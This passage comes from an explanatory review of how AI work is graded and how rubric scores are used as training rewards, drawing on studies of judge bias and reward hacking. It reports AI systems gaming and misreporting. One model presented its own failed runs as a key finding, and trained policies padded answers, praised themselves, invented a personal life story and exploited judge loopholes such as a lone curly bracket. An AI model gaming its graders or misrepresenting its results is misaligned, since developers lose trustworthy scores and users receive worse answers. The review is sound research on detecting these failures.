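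The percentage is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, and Hong and colleagues warn that 65 percent is still a failed task. They would have rejected or sent back all work at that level from a colleague. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The experiment would have passed a check that it had run and produced a results table.

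Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, which fits Wei's verifier's law. They also point out that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks, so an index built from them will tend to overstate how well models do that work.

### Making open-ended work checkable

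The crudest approach is to add a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit, and reward the model for meeting it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *QUBRIC* as a comparison for their own method. The model's score on a test of following format instructions rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its creative-writing score fell from 51.6 to 42.5.

**Likelihood of a reference answer.** If a developer has one good answer to each question, a program can reward reasoning that makes that answer more likely. The policy writes its reasoning, the program adds the reference answer, and the reward is the average (usually geometric) probability that the policy gives to each word of that answer. This method needs no judge, and the answer doesn't have to be a number.

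This method works best for short answers. Suppose the reference is "The ward needs six nurses at night". The word "six" has a probability of .8 after sound reasoning and .1 after faulty reasoning, and every other word has a probability of .9 either way. The reward is .88 for the sound reasoning and .66 for the faulty reasoning. If the same word sits in a 300-word memo, the rewards are .900 and .893, and tiny changes in the other words' probabilities could easily hide the difference. The method also discourages variety among good answers, because reasoning that leads to a better plan than the reference gets a lower reward than reasoning that leads to the reference.

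Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Lu and colleagues that replaces the long answer with a multiple-choice question. It hides a passage of an existing text and offers several candidates to fill the gap. A program can mark the choice, but recognising a good paragraph is easier than writing one.

**Rewriting the question.** Zhang and colleagues narrow each question so that it has a definite core answer. Four models stronger than the one being trained answer the original question, and the system lists the key points in their answers. It then builds a scenario around one or two of those points and writes grading criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with one from the model being trained. It keeps only questions that the model being trained passes between 20 and 50 percent of the time.

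One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When a model rewrote this without key points, the new question was about the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. All four of the policy's answers failed all six criteria. Zhang and colleagues present this as a made-up reference that no model could verify. The society did publish a testosterone guideline that year, so the policy may just not have known the figure. Either way, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The version built on key points described a sports doctor whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, had a level of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

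In their tests, training on rewritten questions worked better than training on the originals, but the rewriting removes the question the user asked. A man worried about his own level needs a normal range and advice on when to see a doctor, and a model could master the powerlifter's case without learning to provide either. The scenarios also call for short answers, so they barely test whether a model can organise a long one.

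A language model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This is easier when the criterion contains the fact to look for, and on such criteria four judges agreed with a fifth at an average kappa of .72. But the judges still differed in leniency. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13.

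**Waiting for outcomes.** A developer can ask for a forecast and score it when the result is known. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, forecasting q gives the best expected score, so the rule rewards honest forecasts.

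Scoring forecasts is also a slow way to learn which model is better. Suppose every event has a true chance of 60 percent, one model always forecasts 60, and another always forecasts 70. Their expected scores are .24 and .25. The difference between their scores on a single event has a standard deviation of about .10, so it takes nearly 400 events before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Developers can avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the model's training data ended, provided no information about the results leaked into that data. But forecasts are only part of advice. The hospital still can't see how the winter would have gone without the memo, so it can't score the memo's most important claim.

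**Mixing checks with a judge.** A program can check the memo's arithmetic while a judge scores its advice:

reward = w × (check passed, 1 or 0) + (1 − w) × (judge's score from 0 to 1).

With w at .7, a memo that fails the check always scores lower than one that passes. But once the policy has learned to pass, every memo in a group gets the same .7, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Suppose four memos all pass and the judge gives them .5, .5, .5 and .6. Their rewards differ by only .03, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the last memo gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −.58. The judge's scores then determine the whole update, however small their weight, so a long run on a mixed reward can turn into training on the judge alone.

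Some developers may prefer to give any memo that fails the check a reward of zero. This stops good prose from making up for bad arithmetic, but a memo with excellent advice and one slip then earns no more than a useless memo.

### Four kinds of grader

Experts cost far more than the alternatives, so a developer can usually afford to have them grade only a sample. The figures below come from different kinds of work, so they are only roughly comparable.

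| Grader | Repeatability | Coverage of what matters | Cost per grade | Known ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Almost perfect | Only what somebody has turned into a test. Maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passed, according to METR | Usually tiny, though writing a good check can take an expert hours | Guessing, exploiting gaps in the tests, finding the published solution |
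| Judge with a rubric | Fairly high when the criteria contain the facts to look for (kappa of about .72 in the study by Zhang and colleagues) | What the rubric's writer thought of | One call, or one for each criterion, which means about ten for a HealthBench conversation | False statements that match a criterion |
| Holistic judge | High for repeated calls to one judge, but judges differ widely in severity | Potentially the whole work, including merits nobody listed, but only as far as the judge notices them | About a cent per call in Sunkavalli's audit | Length, position in a pair, a good-looking fake such as the render described by the Center for AI Safety |
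| Expert panel | Low for one reader, higher for an average (.31 for one of Diederich's readers, about .80 for nine) | Potentially the whole work and how people will use it, within the limits of the experts' knowledge | From about two minutes per comparison of school essays to over an hour per comparison in GDPval | Polish, errors that are hard to spot, arguments that rest on the panel's own assumptions |

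## Rubric scores as training rewards

A developer who has a rubric for the hospital's staffing memo can have a program add up a judge's yes-or-no verdicts and use the total as a training reward. The total replaces a reward for matching a known answer or passing a test, since no program can tell whether the memo gives good advice.

### One training step

Suppose the request for the memo comes with three criteria:

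- recommends enough nurses to satisfy the staffing rule (+5)
- explains how to cover sick leave (+3)
- invents a figure that is not in the hospital's records (−2)

The policy writes several memos, and a judge decides whether each criterion holds for each memo. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula for the reward:

R = (Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria.

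Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A memo that recommends enough nurses, omits sick leave and contains nothing made up gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. It is the first of the four memos below, and GRPO turns their rewards into advantages in the usual way.

| Memo | Enough nurses | Sick leave | Invented figure | Reward | Advantage |
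|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0.2 | −1.37 |

Training then makes the second memo more likely and the fourth less likely. As *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so the update carries no information about which criterion earned the reward. The policy can learn that sick leave matters, but only because memos that cover it keep scoring higher.

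The fourth memo earned 0.2 just for inventing nothing, and a blank page would earn the same. HealthBench's formula, which subtracts points for faults, would give a blank page 0. The two formulas have the same effect in GRPO, because for any one rubric their scores differ only by a constant and a change of scale, both of which GRPO removes. Their effects are no longer the same if the developer raises negative scores to zero.

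Adding up points can also hide important differences. A memo that recommends enough nurses but has no plan for sick leave and includes an invented figure earns 0.5, the same as the third memo, which recommends too few nurses. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, as some exam boards do with a candidate's right and wrong answers. The policy they trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of rubrics than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

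### Rubrics as Rewards

Developers used written principles to generate training feedback before they wrote a rubric for each request. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and compared answers using a fixed list of human-written principles. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this method as closely related to rubric training because it made the standards explicit. But principles that apply to every request can't cover details specific to one request, such as sick leave.

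In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate rubric for each question. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise.

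One of their science rubrics shows what can go wrong. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol, but the rubric has seven criteria, including one that rewards explaining what immulcifiers do. The word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and a model could lose marks for asking what it meant.

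Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and a program computes the weighted average, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best and produced the paper's headline gains.

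Those gains were up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31 percent. The baseline was a policy trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric or a reference answer. When the judge had the reference answer, the rubric's advantage was small.

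A smaller experiment separates these effects. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

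Training with a reference answer alone gained 7.8 points, compared with 12 for the best rubric. The weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues write that even this method "significantly surpasses" it. Labelling the importance of each criterion also seems to have mattered little. In another comparison, the policy scored 37.2 percent with rubrics that labelled criteria as essential, important or optional, and 38.8 percent without the labels.

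The HealthBench test closely resembled the rubric-trained policy's training, since GPT-4o-mini graded responses against a list of medical criteria in both. Mahmoud and colleagues found that on medical criteria GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority of three stronger models 17 percent of the time, more often by being too generous than too strict. The baseline policy had trained with the same judge, so the judge's general biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But only the rubric-trained policy had been trained to satisfy lists of criteria.

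GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because it has an answer key and a program marks nearly all the answers, but the gain there is small. If the baseline policy answered 35 percent of the 198 questions correctly, a relative gain of 7 percent would be about five more correct answers.

### Checklists and a bank of 10,000 rubrics

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. For each request, the model read answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail. The same model scored two answers from the policy on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program could check an item exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's.

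They then trained the policy on the pairs that differed most, using direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. The policy's new answers were never scored during training, so it had less opportunity to exploit the judge than it would have had with GRPO. In early experiments, the policy still sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

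Training with checklists raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it from 78.1 to 76.1. Language models grade InFoBench and most of the other benchmarks the researchers used, but programs grade IFEval, where checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6. The paper's title overstates its results. On Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, training with a conventional reward model produced a score of 55.1, compared with 54.6 for checklists. On AlpacaEval, the scores were 44.8 for the reward model and 36.2 for checklists. Checklists were, however, the only method that improved scores on every benchmark.

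In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a bank of over 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, and used it to train a model called Rubicon. Failing a critical criterion could cancel the whole reward, and very high scores on one criterion brought diminishing returns. After early versions of the model learned to exploit particular criteria, the researchers added a filter that gives zero reward to any answer that praises the user's question or itself.

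Training on about 5,000 examples raised Rubicon's average score on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. More than a third of that rise came from the grading test JudgeMark. Language models grade the writing and emotional-intelligence tests, while programs grade the instruction-following tests. Among the instruction-following tests, the IFEval score fell by 1.85 points and two others rose. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also tested Rubicon and found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and losses on IFEval and IFBench, another test of instruction following.

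Huang and colleagues found that training on one kind of rubric could damage another ability, which they call a seesaw effect. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while one trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 points on an emotional-intelligence test. They therefore trained their model, Rubicon, on instruction following first and creative work afterwards.

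One of their sample answers shows that their rubric didn't reward truth. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the untrained model explained that it was an AI and had no such moments, while Rubicon described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The rubric for this style rewarded authenticity, physical detail and plain, restrained language, but Rubicon's answer wasn't very plain. It included the phrase "a symphony of ache".

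### Showing the policy part of the rubric

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes. If none of its memos mentions sick leave, the three points for sick leave can't affect the update. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with what it calls scaffolding, which puts some of the criteria in the prompt while the policy writes.

In a group of eight answers, the policy gets all the criteria for the first answer, none for the last, and progressively fewer in between. The update treats every answer as a response to the original request, so the policy learns to cover sick leave without the hint. With the best settings, the hints stay almost complete for the first 16 percent of training and are almost gone by 24 percent.

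On 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, graded by a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training, 52.0 after ordinary rubric training and 56.4 after training with scaffolding. Scaffolding accounts for 4.4 points of the 33-point gain. Keeping every criterion in the prompt throughout training produced a score of only 36.8, probably because the policy came to depend on the criteria. On WritingBench, a policy trained to imitate answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the criteria in view scored 62.8, compared with 56.1 for the scaffolded policy.

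A later method, *RISE-RL* (2026), gives hints only about criteria that the policy often misses, and keeps a hinted answer only if it scores above the average for unhinted answers. It improved on ordinary rubric training by 1.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by 3.3 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy.

### A model that grades itself

Rubric training needs many verdicts. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used four answers to each of 32 requests at every step, with about 11 criteria per request, or roughly 1,400 verdicts per step. With a separate judge, scoring took 70 to 80 percent of the time, so they had the model being trained grade its own answers. This roughly halved the scoring time and needed half as many processors. HealthBench's physicians had written the criteria, so the model did not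 set its own standards.

In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with itself as the judge, then tested on the 1,000 hardest with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its score rose from .147 to .500, above the .462 reported for GPT-5. When the judge was instead a fixed copy of the original model, the score rose to .446, so most of the gain did not depend on the judge changing during training. The cause of the remaining gain is less certain, since a second self-grading run with a different setting reached .486.

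Before training, Qwen gave its own answers a score of .288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect in GRPO, because the increase cancels out. Qwen's agreement with physicians, a macro F1 of .670, was not far below GPT-4.1's .709, and it did not decline during training.

The policy's answers grew longer until they reached the length limit. They became more complete and more responsive to the user's situation, but also less concise and harder to read, and the score for communication fell. If patients are the readers, that is a drawback, even though the overall score more than tripled.

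*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the policy write the rubrics as well, after searching for relevant facts and common errors. The third round of this process gave the best overall result.

### Rubrics that change during training

A good rubric can stop being useful because the policy has learned to satisfy it. If every memo in a group recommends enough nurses and covers sick leave, those eight points cancel out, as a program check does when every answer passes it, and only the invented figure affects the update. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *RARE* that some criteria stop distinguishing between answers while others still do, and they adapt the rubric during training.

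New criteria can come from the policy's latest answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences into criteria. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on fixed human-written rubrics. A language model graded both groups on fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, so the improvement was not limited to the criteria used in training.

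*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a research assistant that searches the web and cites its sources. The method also adds rubric criteria based on the current answers of the model being trained.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that changing the criteria is not enough. If a memo contains an invented statistic, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower its score when the judge gives an overall rating, while a fixed penalty would lower it sharply. Every five training steps, their system therefore reviews the criteria, how the judge scores them and how a program combines the scores. A language-model agent looks for faults in recent scores and proposes several changes. The system tests these on the same saved answers and keeps the best one, if any helps.

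They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and tested it with three different models, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, whose scores they averaged.

| Training method | Writing (WritingBench) | Roleplay (CoSER) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each request, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Criteria added during training, as in *DR Tulu* | 56.2 | 59.6 |
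| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On writing, fixed rubrics produced more than three-quarters of the gain that EvoRS did. On roleplay, both rival methods made the policy slightly worse, while EvoRS raised its score by 4.8 points. However, the rival methods were not designed for roleplay, and Li and colleagues ran all the comparisons.

They also trained a policy from the start with EvoRS's final reward system. It scored only 60.6 on roleplay, which supports their view that the reward has to change with the policy. But removing any one of three EvoRS components, such as its memory of past changes, also lowered the score by 1.8 to 3.3 points. Each component may matter that much, or roleplay scores may vary considerably between training runs.

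### How closely the tests resembled the training

Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench. Zhou, Ye and their colleagues trained and tested policies on it, as did Gunjal and colleagues in a smaller experiment. The test conversations were new to the policies, but the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for the training and test conversations, and many conversations share criteria. A policy can therefore learn what those physicians usually reward. Zhou and colleagues also tested their policies on medical questions less similar to the training conversations.

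| Test | Before training | Ordinary rubric training | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, new conversations | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| LLMEval-Med, other open-ended questions | 48.0 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| MedQA, multiple choice | 61.8 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| MedMCQA, multiple choice | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.5 |

The gain shrinks as the test becomes less like the reward. The HealthBench gain may still be real, because multiple-choice exams mainly test knowledge and a model can give much better advice without learning new facts. But the pattern suggests that the policy mostly learned to present what it already knew. A result for the plain Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying. Ordinary rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 8.5 to 42.0, while its MedQA score fell from 55.3 to 48.2. With scaffolding, its MedQA score rose to 58.2.

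Scores from language-model judges are also hard to compare between studies. Zhou and colleagues tested Rubicon on three of the benchmarks that its developers had used. The two teams' scores were close on IFEval, which is graded by programs (82.4 and 81.7). On the two writing benchmarks, which are graded by language models, Zhou and colleagues got 73.0 and 66.4, while the developers had reported 80.1 and 81.9. The teams may have used different judges or settings for the policy, but these gaps are larger than most of the gains in these studies.

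The firmest evidence comes from comparisons that keep the same judge and change only the rubric. Gunjal et al. and Viswanathan et al. both found that training produced a better policy when the judge had criteria for each request than when it gave an unguided rating. A developer who has already chosen a judge therefore has good reason to write rubrics for it. Language models or programs produced all of these scores, so it is still unknown whether physicians would prefer the resulting answers. Testing with a different judge, as Li et al. did, only partly solves this problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each policy with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and warns that even the stronger one is not ground truth.

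## What training pressure does to a grade

We can write a judge's score for a memo as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise.

Bias is what the judge consistently adds or subtracts for features that shouldn't matter, such as length. Noise is the part of the score that changes from one call to the next. Training uses only the total of quality, bias and noise, so it favours memos that are good, memos that suit the judge's biases and memos that scored high by chance.

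*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to define reward hacking, which occurs when the bias in a model's answers keeps rising while their quality stays flat or falls. Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it only stands in for the quality they want.

Suppose the three parts of a score are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 for quality, 0.5 for bias and 0.5 for noise. Their variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so quality accounts for two-thirds of the variance in scores and, on average, two-thirds of the gain from picking high scores. The best-scoring of 16 memos will average 2.16 points above the mean, with 1.44 points coming from quality, 0.36 from bias and 0.36 from noise.

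Now suppose training has made the memos more alike, so that quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, while the judge stays the same. Quality's share of the gain is now 0.09/0.59, or 15 percent. The best-scoring memo is only 0.21 points better than average, but its bias is 0.57 points above average, a larger gap than before. Only quality and bias carry over to the policy's next memo, so quality's share of the lasting gain falls from 80 to 26 percent.

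The untrained model's memos differ much more in quality than later ones do, so a judge can be good enough early in training and fail later without getting any worse. Testing it on the untrained model's memos won't reveal this problem.

The judge's error rate can also change, because the policy starts to write kinds of answers the test didn't include. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent once a stronger model was writing them. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the check accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. After about 50 training steps, it accepted almost every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to get close.

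The bell-curve example is too optimistic in assuming that picking high scores always raises quality at least slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same split between quality and noise, but notes that it can't explain the paper's own experiments, in which quality did not always rise with the score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if a judge's very large errors are common enough compared with very good answers, selecting more and more strictly for high scores eventually yields answers of only average quality. For example, suppose one memo in 10,000 is like the trick essays written for e-rater and contains a phrase that earns 10 undeserved points. Nearly every memo that scores 8 points above the mean will contain the phrase, and those memos will be hardly better than average.

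Quality can also fall if the judge favors changes that make the memo worse. If a page of padding adds 0.4 points of bias and lowers quality by 0.1 points, the score still rises by 0.3.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for two failures in rubric training: a judge that credits criteria an answer doesn't meet, and a rubric that omits something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

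Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions, and the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked those criteria. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing, but in medicine the panel's score rose only from .25 to .38 by step 250 and then slipped to .36. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. When trained on medicine with the weak judge, 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

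Some of the rise may come from inconsistent grading rather than hacking. Once a policy stops improving, many of the new credits go to borderline criteria that the judge credits at one check and not at the next, and a weak judge is often wrong about those. But the strong judge's runs showed no upward trend, and a separate test on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, supports the main finding. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent and ended at 31.6.

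The judges' mistakes were of three types, which are easy to picture with the staffing memo:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent of wrong credits).** The criterion asks for a sick-leave plan and its cost, and the memo gives only the plan.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6 percent).** The criterion asks the memo to say why the ward needs six nurses. The memo only recommends six, and the judge fills in the reason.
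- **Loose matching (29.4 percent).** The criterion asks for two extra nurses on weekend nights, and the memo discusses weekend staffing in general.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate lines should therefore help with either judge.

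The panel may be no more accurate than the strong judge. Compared with the verdicts of medical and science experts, the panel's members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge had 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the panel rejects something the strong judge has credited, the panel could well be the one that is wrong. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, about four to six points lower than the strong judge, but this modest difference in accuracy on fixed answers became a large one in training.

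### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare answers to 500 questions from the original model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

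The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column shows the change when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
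| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or other faults made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

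Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise when the policy satisfied more presence criteria on a given question. The policy seems to have made more claims without becoming less accurate. The panel rates factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if each of its claims is just as likely to be true.

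The judges without the rubric still had instructions to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the original model, and other sensible instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 percent of conversations, and judges without it preferred the original on 57 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5 percent of their weight on faults. That could explain the 68 percent but not the 57 percent, because the judges without the rubric never saw those criteria.

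Each setup had only one training run, and the reference panel consisted of models. The explanation also rests on correlations, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics that gave faults more weight to see whether the reversal disappeared.

### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B. After training, the policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this to awarding points for each criterion separately, which lets a policy miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy reminders, such as to drink plenty of water. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case,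 one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers then retrained the model several times, mostly keeping the criteria word for word and changing one other thing.

| Training reward | Score on the separate criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Points for each criterion, added up | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
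| One overall rating based on the whole list | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a fault that cancels it | 36.8 |

Adding up points is part of the problem, since grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss and an overall rating recovered almost 40 percent. But every method left more than 60 percent of the loss, so something else must matter too, perhaps the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Length alone explains little, because answers 42 percent shorter did hardly any better.

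The reversal also depends on the kind of work. In creative writing, the score on criteria outside training rose by 16 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of comparisons and another preferred it in 90 percent. Because two capable judges disagreed that much about the same answers, people need to check a reversal that rests on judges' opinions.

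### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers know the bias because they put it there. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another checks whether it contains a planted feature. The reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (feature present, 1 or 0).

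The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on HealthBench, with one feature per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it may have written the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The policy found some biases much sooner than others. For each feature, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

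| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessings | Medical advice | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical advice | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | Medical advice | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. If a feature tends to accompany good answers, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon writes it often enough to collect the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Such biases, including the familiar one toward longer essays, are hard for a developer to notice in ordinary answers because the feature and the quality go together there.

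After hacking began, all the features spread quickly except the fixed format. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format correctly only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the others.

On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the planted bias for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. Another test might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

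How often the policy produces a feature also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied tricks that replace the answer altogether, such as a lone curly bracket that some judges mark as correct. They predicted that a policy would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts.

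Suppose the policy generates 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 4 percent of them and fools the judge 30 percent of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that appears in 1 percent and fools the judge 90 percent of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times, so the policy should find the first trick sooner even though the judge is much more vulnerable to the second.

The test used a small model, mathematics problems and seven judges. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a trick, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that trick in only six of those runs. The policy exploited tricks only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so a successful trick stands out more from its group.

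Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the tricks first, because the untrained model used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The experiment therefore shows which trick a policy comes to favor once several are available, but gives less evidence of how often a policy would discover one unaided. In practice, a developer who audits a judge should also look at what the policy already writes.

### Better judges

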